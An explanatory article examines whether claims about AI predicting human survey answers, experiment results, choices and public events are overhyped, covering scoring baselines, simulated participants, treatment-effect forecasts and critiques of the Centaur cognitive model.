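# Is AI's ability to predict people and society overhyped?

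## What is claimed, and how predictions about people are scored

Researchers and companies use artificial intelligence to predict what people will answer, choose and do, and how elections, wars and other public events will turn out. Most current systems are large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained to predict text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A user can ask an LLM directly for a forecast, such as how likely a party is to win or how far a leaflet will shift opinion. The user can also give the LLM a description of a person, called a persona, and have it answer as that person would. Repeating this for thousands of personas and counting the answers gives a simulated survey. Simulated surveys could save market researchers and social scientists the time and money it takes to survey people.

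People with quite different stakes in such systems have made large claims for them. A Stanford research group had GPT-4 predict how Americans would respond to 476 treatments from past experiments, and *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) reported that the results were "as accurate as human experts' predictions". Simile, a company that sells simulated customers and survey panels, said on its website in 2026 that it is building a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation". The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance at traditional forecasting questions". Elon Musk, who runs the AI laboratory xAI, said that "the ability to predict the future is the best measure of intelligence" while promoting his Grok 4 model's results on a forecasting benchmark, according to the blog post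 *Foresight is not intelligence* (2025). In August 2026 he added that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, in a post that Marcus (2026) reproduces and disputes in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*.

Of these, only the Stanford statement reports the result of a particular study. Simile describes an aim. Alexander was summing up several contests, and his qualifier "traditional" matters because the same essay reports that, about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win. Musk's remark about intelligence implies that Grok 4 forecasts well but doesn't quantify how well. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reports that the model's launch in July 2025 featured a forecast giving the Dodgers a 21.6% chance of winning baseball's World Series.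 A single probability like this can't establish much about a forecaster, whether or not the Dodgers win.

### Four targets

The claims also concern different things that one might want to predict:

- a group average or total, such as support for a tax, or a treatment effect (the average difference an intervention makes compared with a control group in an experiment);
- one particular person's answer or choice;
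- a life outcome, such as whether someone will lose a job or finish school;
- a public event, such as who wins an election or whether two countries go to war.

Aggregate predictions are about averages and groups. Individual predictions are about what one particular person will answer, choose or experience, and they are usually much harder. Suppose 60 of 100 people favour a policy. A model that predicts 60% support has made a perfect aggregate prediction, even if it has no information about any of the individuals. If it then has to predict each person's view, it can answer "in favour" every time and be right 60 times, but it can't reliably do better without information that tells the people apart.

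Aaru, a start-up that surveys simulated people in place of real ones, has run into this gap itself. Roytburg (2026), in *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients*, reported that the company simulated the nearly 2 million New Yorkers who voted in a mayoral primary and came within 2,000 votes of the final count. When it tried to simulate Donald Trump and the central banker Jerome Powell, it could not predict accurately, even with decades of their public statements to work from. "It doesn't matter how much data you have on somebody," said Ned Koh, one of the founders. A mistake about one voter tends to cancel against the opposite mistake about another, and a prediction about Powell has no such help. (Mistakes that all lean the same way do not cancel, so a simulated electorate can still be badly wrong.)

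Other sellers still make claims about individuals. In November 2026 the New York start-up millionways launched Thorsten-4, a model that builds a profile of a person from material such as interview transcripts and emails and simulates how that person might respond in different situations. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026) examines the company's claim of 90% accuracy for the model, whose uses include hiring. An employer who buys such a profile presumably wants to know how a candidate will behave in the job months later, which is closer to a life outcome than to an interview answer. The article cites a meta-analysis of more than 85,000 people in which an older technique, counting words in categories such as pronouns and emotional language, explained about 5% of the variation. Thorsten-4 may well do better than word counts, but so large a jump needs a clear explanation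 of what the 90% refers to.

News coverage also blurs what is being predicted. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions*, from August 2026, had a headline about ChatGPT "predicting human thoughts", but the finding concerned aggregate response patterns. Persuading people is a different ability from predicting them. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan treat the two as separate areas in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

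### Scoring a prediction

The percentage of predictions that come true is almost meaningless on its own. Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, where even a perfect record is unimpressive. Any score therefore needs a baseline, a simple prediction method that a system must beat. For a choice between two options, a coin toss is right half the time, and always naming the more popular option is right at least as often.

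Live Science's *New AI system can 'predict human behavior in any situation'* reported in July 2025 that Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million decisions from psychology experiments, was 64% accurate. How good that is depends on the baseline, since 64% would be remarkable for a choice among ten equally popular options but poor for a choice that nearly everyone makes the same way.

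Studies of treatment effects often report a correlation (r), a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely predictions rise and fall with the outcomes, regardless of scale. Average error is the mean distance between prediction and outcome. One forecaster can have a higher correlation than another and also a larger average error. Suppose three videos raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and two forecasters have predicted these effects.

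| | Video 1 | Video 2 | Video 3 | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | 1 | 2 | 3 | | |
| Ann's guesses | 4 | 8 | 12 | 1.0 | 6 points |
| Ben's guesses | 2 | 2 | 2 | undefined | 0.7 points |

Ann knows which video works best but not how much any of them will achieve. Ben's error is far smaller, but he can't tell the videos apart. The Stanford group's headline figure of 0.85 is a correlation, so it supports a claim about ranking treatments but doesn't measure how well GPT-4 judged the size of their effects. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that predictions can account for, so predictions with a correlation of 0.85 can account for 72% of it. The 5% for word counts corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.22.

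How good an average error is depends on what it is compared with. Koh's evidence for Aaru, in Roytburg's account, includes an Ernst & Young survey in which 82% of respondents said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. Koh puts the real figure at 20% to 30%. When Aaru's simulated respondents answered the same survey, without access to the human results, roughly 40% said they would keep the manager. So the simulation was off by 10 to 20 points and the human survey by 52 to 62, though the simulation's estimate was still 1.3 to 2 times the real level. What people say they will do is also a weak baseline for predicting what they do, and a bank's records of past heirs would have been a stronger one. In the New York primary, an error of 2,000 votes in 2 million is 0.1%, but Roytburg gives no rival forecast of the same race, and a company can choose which of its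 successes to mention.

Forecasts of events usually come as probabilities, and the standard measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens, because the gap is 0.2, and 0.64 if it does not. Grok 4's forecast of 21.6% for the Dodgers would score about 0.61 after a win and 0.05 after a loss. We can't tell from one score whether 21.6% was a sensible estimate, because that takes a long run of forecasts.

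Even over a long run, a Brier score has to be compared with a baseline. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25. If only one in ten of the events asked about happens, a forecaster who answers 0.1 every time, without reading the questions, averages 0.09. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare, and a fair comparison gives the AI and the humans the same questions at the same time.

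Human inconsistency limits the score for any prediction about individuals. People who take the same survey twice, two weeks apart, change some of their answers. If they repeat 80% of them, researchers treat 80% as the retest ceiling, roughly the most that anyone could predict. A simulation that matches 68% of the answers has reached 85% of that ceiling. The ceiling is rough because a predictor can sometimes beat it. Someone who says "yes" nine times in ten agrees with their own earlier answer 82% of the time, but a predictor that always says "yes" for them is right 90% of the time. The much-repeated 85% for simulated people is a ratio to the retest ceiling. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports it correctly, but *Meet your AI twin*, Brodsky's article for IBM, presents it as plain accuracy. Simile now claims 85% to 99%, depending on the group, and The Next Web (2026) points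 out that these figures are the company's own. A buyer can't tell how good they are without knowing the ceiling and the baseline.

A model can also score well because the test questions or their answers were in its training data or search results, a problem called contamination. It may then be recalling a published experiment's result instead of predicting it. The Stanford group checked for this with studies published after GPT-4's training and found the same level of accuracy, which is good evidence against simple recall. But Luke Hewitt, a member of the group, told Miller that newer models are harder to vet, because their training data include more recent studies and because LLMs have started to search the web. Testing them may require an archive of studies that have never been online. Questions about events that haven't happened yet largely avoid the problem, which is one reason to give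 weight to live forecasting tournaments.

### What "human level" can mean

"Human-level" prediction might mean matching the median layperson, one expert, the pooled forecast of a group of experts, or the median forecast of a group of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts in tournaments). A system can meet some of these standards without meeting the others.

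Pooled forecasts are hard to beat because the forecasters' errors partly cancel. Suppose three experts estimate a vote share at 20%, 30% and 46%, and the result is 30%. Their errors average almost 9 points, but the mean of their guesses is 32%, only 2 points off. An AI with an error of 5 points beats two of the experts but loses to the one who was exactly right and to the pool. Its maker could truthfully advertise that it outperforms most of the experts, even though simply averaging their guesses gives a more accurate estimate.

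In the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters competed with AI bots on the forecasting website Metaculus. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals as a team finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. Ranked individually, however, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The result also depends on which bots are included, since a team of all 274 finished about 12 points behind the professionals. Alexander's "equal or beat" fits the contest between the two teams of ten and the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which an AI won for the first time that September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). It fits the individual rankings less well. The Stanford result is similarly ambiguous, since "human experts"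 could mean a typical academic or the average of many.

### When a claim is overhyped

A claim counts as overhyped when it is stronger than the measurement behind it, even if the measurement is sound. "In any situation" is too strong for Centaur and would be too strong for Simile, however useful they turn out to be, because nobody has tested either in more than a small range of situations. Hewitt, speaking of his own line of work, says users have to ask whether their case is close enough to the ones on which researchers have validated a model. In most instances, he told Miller, they do not yet have "that level of confidence".

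The opposite error, crediting AI with less than the measurements show, needs testing just as much. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville revises his own earlier dismissal. In 2025 he wrote that, on politics and society, even the top LLMs "still can't compete with the best human forecasters", and he suspected they might be the wrong tool for the job. By August 2026 he thought AI forecasters were close to human performance. (He discloses that he has been working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.) He still believes his 2025 sentence was probably true when he wrote it. Someone who repeated it now without looking at a newer measurement would be underrating the systems.

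## Predicting the results of social science experiments

In a simple survey experiment, researchers show a message to a random half of the participants and something neutral to the other half, then compare the two groups' answers to the same question. The claim that GPT-4 can predict the results as well as human experts comes from Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer, the group behind the Stanford study in the previous section. They released a working paper in 2024 and published the final version in *Nature* in 2026. They used 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The original researchers had preregistered all of them, meaning they filed their plans before collecting data and so had little room to pick out flattering results afterwards. The *Nature* version covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants; the working paper covered 476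 effects and about 14,000 fewer participants.

### How GPT-4 made its predictions

Ashokkumar's team gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the message from the experiment and the survey question, and asked it to estimate how that person would answer. They did this for a representative sample of hypothetical people under each condition of the experiment. They then averaged the simulated answers within each condition and subtracted one average from the other, as they would have done with real participants, rather than asking GPT-4 for the size of the effect directly. If support for a tax averages 58 out of 100 among simulated readers of a leaflet and 54 among simulated people who haven't read it, the predicted effect is 4 points.

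*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and measured effects. For unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, the correlation was 0.90. The final version also reports high correlations for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This makes the work easier to check, because a company can change or retire a model like GPT-4 without notice.

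In the working paper, the group described GPT-4 as "equaling or surpassing the predictive accuracy of human forecasters". In the published version, they changed this to accuracy "similar to pooled human forecasts". The new wording drops the suggestion that GPT-4 was more accurate, but it also compares GPT-4 with the pooled forecast, which is a harder standard. GPT-4 was therefore probably more accurate than a typical individual forecaster and about as accurate as the pooled forecast.

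The group also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, large studies that each test many interventions or outcomes on the same pool of people. Across these 606 effects the correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. Treatments in a megastudy often aim at the same outcome and have similar effects, which probably makes them harder to rank than treatments from 70 unrelated experiments. But a government or charity with several draft messages wants help choosing among similar treatments, so the megastudies are the more relevant test for it.

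### Right order, wrong size

GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, as the economist Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology stresses in a commentary on the study. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The predictions correlate perfectly with the real effects, but they are off by 1, 2 and 3 points. Predicting no effect for any of the messages would be just as far off.

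Whether this matters depends on the decision. A charity that has already decided to send one of the three messages can trust the model to pick the best. But if a message is worth printing only when it gains at least 3.5 points, a charity that relies on the model will waste money printing two of them. Doubled effects would also lead a researcher planning a study to recruit only about a quarter of the participants needed, because the number required to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size.

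Halving every prediction in the example would remove the error. In practice, the correction works only if predictions for the new experiment are exaggerated about as much as those for the old ones. Researchers can find that out only by running some experiments of the same kind with people.

Ashokkumar's team surveyed 460 social scientists about how they would probably use such predictions and what risks they saw. The team then used the two archives to assess several of these uses, including pilot testing, choosing between interventions and identifying published effects that need replication. Bickley reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, as one would expect if people and the model make partly different mistakes. GPT-4 did broadly well across demographic groups, though it was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican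 samples. To study misuse, the team tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Even if a model won't write such content, someone may still be able to use it to choose the most harmful of what already exists.

### Other experiments with older models

GPT-4 also matched experts on a large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the measured effects, against 0.87 for the aggregated forecasts of 119 human experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5, its predecessor, was only 0.07. In a follow-up, people from a university's subject pool forecast more accurately when they could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4. These results all concern one experiment, so the near-tie with the experts is weaker evidence than the results from the 70 experiments in the Stanford archive. But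 the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is too large to attribute to a lucky set of questions.

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) found less favorable results in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, where GPT-4 took the part of participants in 154 experiments from psychology and management journals. They gave it the original scenarios, collected one and a half times as many answers as the human studies had, and ran the original statistical analyses. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the significant main effects, meaning that its answers also showed a significant effect in the same direction. For interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another (say, a message that works only on young people), the figure was 47%. GPT-4's effects were on average 1.43 times as large as the human ones.

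But when the human study had found no significant effect, GPT-4's answers produced one anyway in 71.6% of cases. If half of the treatments a researcher is considering really work, the simulation would, at these rates, flag 76% of the treatments that work and about 72% of those that don't. Of the flagged treatments, 51% would work, compared with 50% of all the treatments considered. This somewhat understates GPT-4's accuracy, since some of the original studies may have had too few participants to detect real effects. One reason for the false alarms is that simulated participants tend to vary less than people do, so small differences between groups too easily count as statistically significant.

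The published version of the study covers 156 experiments and several models. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models replicated up to 81% of main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. On socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, the replication rate fell from 77% to 42%. Cui and colleagues suspect that training LLMs to avoid offensive answers makes them poor stand-ins for people.

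Field experiments are a harder test, because they measure what people do in ordinary life, such as whether job seekers find work after a training course. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested a GPT model on 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals. For each conclusion, the model received the set-up of the experiment and had to choose between the real conclusion, its reverse, and a statement that the two variables were unrelated. It chose correctly 78% of the time.

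Random guessing would be right a third of the time. A better baseline is about half, because someone who knows that journals prefer to publish effects can usually rule out "unrelated" and guess between the other two answers. So 78% is an achievement, though it covers only the direction of effects. Chen and colleagues removed the numbers from conclusions that had them, turning "Job training increases income by 30%" into "Job training increases income". The model may also have read about many of the experiments, which date from 2000 to 2024. Chen and colleagues ran a separate check on papers from 2024, but economics papers often circulate for years before a journal publishes them, so the model may have seen some of those too.

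The researchers put each question to the model repeatedly. It was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. Averaging repeated answers therefore doesn't correct the worst cases, and users can't identify those cases by checking whether the model's answers are consistent. The failures were concentrated in experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, largely the same areas where Cui and colleagues found GPT-4 weak.

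Experiments with groups add another difficulty because participants talk to one another before they decide. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated three foreign-policy tasks with simulated participants, run mainly on GPT-4o. In one task, participants chose a response to an epidemic described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. The simulated participants decided alone, in groups of equals, or as advisers to a leader. The individual results agreed with the human ones in all three tasks, and the group effects were in the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because random guessing would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time. The human results had also been public since 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the model may have seen them in training.

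### Forecasts by 2026 models

Most of these findings concern GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and its close relatives. The best test of newer models is the economist Eva Vivalt's November 2026 paper, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* She compared forecasts by six models with results that became public only after each model's knowledge cutoff. She gave the models, which had no web access, each study's preregistered plan and asked directly for the size of each effect, without simulating participants. For example, the models had to predict how much a set of pricing offers would change the share of an online shop's visitors who bought something.

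For GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the test, 862 questions from 21 papers qualified. Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's outcomes spread. Astra's average error was 0.098 SD. On a test where scores have an SD of 15 points, as IQ scores do, that would be an error of about 1.5 points. Someone who always guessed the average effect from the other papers would be off by about 1.8 points, so by this measure Astra's advantage is only about 20%. It looks better on squared errors, which give more weight to large misses:

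| Forecast | Mean squared error, papers since May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Some of the remaining error comes from the experiments themselves, since a study with a limited number of participants measures its effect imprecisely. Where Vivalt could subtract this noise, Astra's squared error was 55% lower than that of guessing the average effect. Most of the models performed similarly. GPT-5.5, Astra and three Anthropic models all scored between 0.021 and 0.024, while GPT-5.1 was clearly the weakest.

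Vivalt mostly did not find the doubling of predicted effects that Ashokkumar's team found in GPT-4. If real effects are plotted against predicted ones, predictions of the right scale give a line with a slope of 1, while those in the example with the three messages give a slope of 0.5. Vivalt found slopes of 0.86 to 0.90 for Astra and two of the Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the models, because Vivalt also asked about economic interventions instead of survey messages, and asked for the effect itself instead of inferring it from simulated answers.

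The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. Five of the six models' ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time, while GPT-5.1 was overconfident, at 65%. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to be further off, which gives users some warning about which forecasts to distrust, and more than Chen and colleagues' users would have had.

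The main worry with results this good is that the models saw the papers' findings in training. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures of each result, such as conference talks, and asked the models to flag any result they recognised. They flagged none in the papers she kept, but did recognise some in papers she had excluded because of earlier disclosure. She then removed each model's most accurately forecast papers one by one, up to about half of the sample, in case those had leaked. The models still beat the average-effect guess on the rest.

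Selection is a more serious limitation. Only 1,459 of the initial 14,103 questions remained, because most had no clear match among the reported results or failed later checks. Vivalt acknowledges that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast. Her results show that current models beat simple baselines on economic experiments, but they don't show whether the models beat economists, because she didn't put the same questions to human experts.

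### Using simulated participants as evidence

A good record can be a reason to trust a model's forecasts. Some researchers want to go further and use simulated answers as data in place of a survey they would otherwise have run. Hullman and colleagues examine what would have to be true for this to work. The usual practice is to show that a model reproduces some human results and then use it on related questions for which no human data exist. They think this is fine for exploring ideas but inadequate for confirming them.

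Hullman and colleagues use a framework from the economist Jens Ludwig and co-authors, in which the substitution would be valid under two conditions. First, the model must not have trained on the kind of material the researcher is testing it with, or its test score will overstate how well it does elsewhere. Second, its errors must not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. Even an accurate model can easily violate the second condition. Suppose a study compares donations by supporters of two parties, and the model guesses slightly too high for one party and slightly too low for the other. The errors may average zero over the whole sample, yet the estimated difference between the parties is wrong. In one demonstration that Hullman and colleagues cite, labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%, and 95% confidence intervals contained the true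 value about 40% of the time.

Treatment effects are vulnerable for the same reason. If a simulated control group scores 1 point too low and a simulated treatment group scores 1 point too high, both are close to the human data, but a 2-point effect is estimated as 4 points. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) found this pattern in an experiment that tested 11 ways of changing people's climate beliefs, policy support and behaviour, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three LLMs simulated each participant's answers. They were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100, almost as accurate as simple regressions fitted to human data, which were off by 23 to 24. But on the treatment effects, the LLMs were off by about 9 points and the regressions by about 4.

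Making the simulated answers more realistic could make the estimated treatment effects less accurate. When Li and Ji showed the models examples of answers from similar people, the simulated answers moved closer to the real ones, but the errors in the treatment effects grew in eight of nine comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of behaviour, the error rose from 8 points to 44. A researcher who had only a human control group to check against would have chosen this prompt, because it gave the most lifelike answers. The simulated participants were also more consistent than real people. The correlation between climate beliefs and climate action was 0.11 among the human participants and 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini.

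All three models were small, cheap and dated by 2026, so 9 points is a poor guide to how GPT-6 Astra would perform. But even with a better model, researchers would still need to check predicted treatment effects separately from simulated answers. Fine-tuning a model on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments brought its simulated answers 26% closer to the human distributions in studies it had not seen, but given Li and Ji's evidence, we can't assume that its predicted treatment effects improved as much. Realistic answers are also hard to produce. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups.

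One could object that Hullman and colleagues hold LLMs to a higher standard than social scientists apply to human subjects. Many experiments use students or paid online workers, who aren't representative of most people. Zhu and colleagues point out that researchers came to accept online workers after repeated comparisons had shown similar treatment effects. LLMs could gain acceptance in the same way. They have partly done so for short, text-based survey experiments on Americans, at least for ranking treatments. Few such comparisons exist for other experiments or populations. In a review of 53 studies that compared LLMs with human subjects, only the Stanford study compared the models' predictions on new scenarios with human predictions of the same results.

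### Adding predictions to human data

Researchers can also use a biased model without inheriting its bias. Suppose they survey 200 people and find average support of 54 out of 100 for a policy. A model's predictions for those same 200 people average 60, and its predictions for 10,000 others from the same population average 57. The model is 6 points too high for the people surveyed, which would make an estimate based on its predictions alone unreliable. But it predicts 3 points more support among the 200 than among the 10,000, which suggests that the sample is, by chance, unusually supportive. The researchers can therefore lower their estimate from 54 to 51. The model's general tendency to overestimate support doesn't affect this correction, because it raises both of the model's averages.

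This method is called prediction-powered inference, and the general formula for an average is:

corrected average = human average − λ × (model's average for the people surveyed − model's average for the larger group)

The example uses λ = 1. Researchers set λ lower when the predictions track people's answers poorly, and at 0 they ignore the model. With reasonably large samples and a well-chosen λ, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human data alone. To estimate a treatment effect, researchers can correct the treatment and control averages separately, then subtract the control average from the treatment average.

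Adding AI predictions to human data has so far brought modest gains in precision. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combination was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions, so it took at least 78 predicted decisions to add as much precision as one more human decision. A model that is good at predicting averages may add so little because the gain depends on how well it predicts individual people's answers. Even with unlimited predictions, the method multiplies the effective sample by at most 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the predictions and those answers. A model that predicts the average perfectly but can't tell one person from another therefore adds nothing. A correlation of 0.35 adds at most 14%, and doubling the sample requires a correlation of about 0.71.

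Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, are more hopeful about this approach, although they too call replacing human subjects with simulations "unreliable". They work out when several such corrections improve precision, and provide software that helps researchers divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Hullman and colleagues also favour statistical correction over substitution. But they caution that by the time researchers have enough human data to measure a model's bias reliably, they may have enough to answer their question without the model.

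Simulation can also help before any human data exist, by screening many possible designs so that researchers test only the most promising ones on people. Hullman and colleagues caution that most candidate effects in social science are small or absent, so even a slight bias in the model will fill the shortlist with false leads. In four simulated social scenarios, LLMs correctly predicted the direction of 10 of the 12 causal links, and the two they missed were among the smaller effects. Vivalt suggests using the models to direct research money towards questions where their forecast ranges are wide and the answer could change a policy. This approach relies on the models' uncertainty estimates, which were reliable in her data, and still uses experiments on people to measure the effects.

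## Predicting people's choices in psychology experiments

The Stanford group and Vivalt tested predictions of average effects. Centaur, the model that Live Science described as 64% accurate, predicts each choice a person makes during a psychology experiment. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight LLM from Meta. They fine-tuned Llama (continued its training on a narrower set of texts) using Psych-101, a dataset they had assembled from 160 experiments on topics such as gambling, memory, learning and planning. It covers about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices.

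Each text in Psych-101 is a transcript of one participant's whole session. In one experiment, participants choose between two spaceships, land on a planet and ask an alien for treasure. Each spaceship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other one, and the chance of getting treasure from each alien slowly changes. The transcript starts with the rules and describes every round, including which key the participant pressed, where they landed and whether they found treasure or junk. Given the transcript up to some point, Centaur assigns a probability to each key the participant might press next.

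### How Centaur scored

Binz's group measured accuracy by negative log-likelihood. For each choice, they took the probability p that the model gave to the option the person chose, and computed −ln p. A probability of 1 scores 0, 0.5 scores 0.69 and 0.1 scores 2.30, so lower scores are better and confident mistakes raise the score most. A model's score is the average over all choices.

The group trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with Llama before fine-tuning and with specialised models, which are formulas that psychologists have developed for particular kinds of task. Centaur scored better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the group compared them. It also did well in experiments that were missing from its training data:

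| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Spaceship task retold with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions from a law school test | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 is what a model would get by always giving 64% to the option the person went on to choose, and 0.56 corresponds to 57%. So Centaur's lead is clear, but people's choices remain hard to predict. (The 64% accuracy that Live Science reported seems to be something else. It matches the paper's figure for a single game, in which Centaur took the part of a participant and guessed what other people would do.)

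The specialised models were also at a disadvantage because Binz's group gave each of them one set of parameters for all participants. Psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Centaur, however, could infer from the transcript that someone was unusually cautious, for example. In the task with a third option, the specialised model used parameters from a task with two options. Its score of 0.98 was little better than the 1.10 for random guessing among three options.

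Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who was not involved in the research, said in the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All* that Centaur could do all these tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject". Several groups have since tested this claim.

### Inhuman memory

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Binz's group never tested Centaur severely enough. Bowers's team tried it on tasks where human limits are well known. People can usually repeat a list of about seven digits, but Centaur could recall up to 256, Jeffrey Bowers said in an interview quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software It Is Alive* (2025). With suitable prompting, it also gave reaction times of 1 millisecond.

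Centaur's memory failures were unlike people's too. Peters (2025) reports in *Computational Cognitive Science Lecture 18* that it either kept a whole list or lost all of it, while people typically drop or swap a few digits. Yet on lists as long as those Binz's group had used, it predicted people's answers better than the specialised models did. Centaur had apparently learned how people perform on such lists without having anything like the memory limit that causes their errors, since an LLM can look back at every digit in its prompt. Oh and Linzen (2026) describe a similar problem with LLMs as models of human reading, where stronger memory and far more training data make them better than people at predicting the next word.

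The millisecond reaction times are less damaging than they sound, because Centaur carries some information about timing. Binz's group found that people tended to take longer over choices where Centaur was less certain, and that its uncertainty tracked response times better than the specialised models' uncertainty did. This helps a researcher predict which questions people will answer slowly, but not how fast a person could possibly respond.

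### Misleading instructions

If Centaur predicts people's choices from the description of the task, its predictions should get worse when the description is wrong. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. In one of them, participants learn which trees grow well in two gardens, and press I to plant a tree or J to reject it. Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time, regardless of the rest of the text.

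Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. It also did so when Liu and Ding deleted the instructions. When they deleted everything except the list of earlier key presses, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two tasks. They conclude that Centaur doesn't understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat a choice or alternate. Xie and Zhu (2025) had already raised the same concern in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*.

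The order to press J is weak evidence because the transcript that followed it came from someone who had never received the order and who also pressed other keys. A model whose only job is to predict that person's next choice should disregard the order. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using more than the key presses. Still, the J test suggests that Centaur may hardly respond when an instruction is reworded, which would make it a poor guide to how people would react to the new wording.

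Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader version of the test. They fine-tuned smaller LLMs on Psych-101 and removed information from the transcripts of 27 experiments step by step. After each step, they calculated how much of the model's advantage over random guessing remained. For example, if guessing scores 0.69, the full transcript 0.45 and a stripped one 0.57 (lower is better), half of the advantage remains.

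| What the transcript still contained | Advantage over guessing that remained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Earlier choices, with placeholders for what people saw and won | −12% |
| Earlier choices only | −26% |

Liu and Ding were therefore right that instructions matter little. But these models did need information about what the participants had seen and what had happened after each choice, which they would not have needed just to continue patterns of key presses. Oh and Gobet found that Xie and Zhu's result held on two tasks where each choice depends heavily on the last, but not on average. The negative scores probably overstate somewhat how much the models relied on this information. A model that lacked it could still guess at random, so scores below that level suggest that the odd-looking transcripts also impaired the models' predictions.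 Oh and Gobet stripped transcripts for their own models, which had up to 14 billion parameters, so the result extends to the 70-billion-parameter Centaur only by analogy.

### Predicting one choice and producing a whole run

A model can predict a person's next choice well and still behave nothing like a person when it makes all the choices itself. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a model that just repeats the previous choice. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines for 100 rounds. The left machine pays out more often for the first 50 rounds and the right one after that. The player chooses left for 55 rounds, notices the change and chooses right for the other 45. The model correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If it plays the game itself and starts on the left, it chooses left all 100 times, so it never shows the reaction to the change that the experiment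 is meant to measure.

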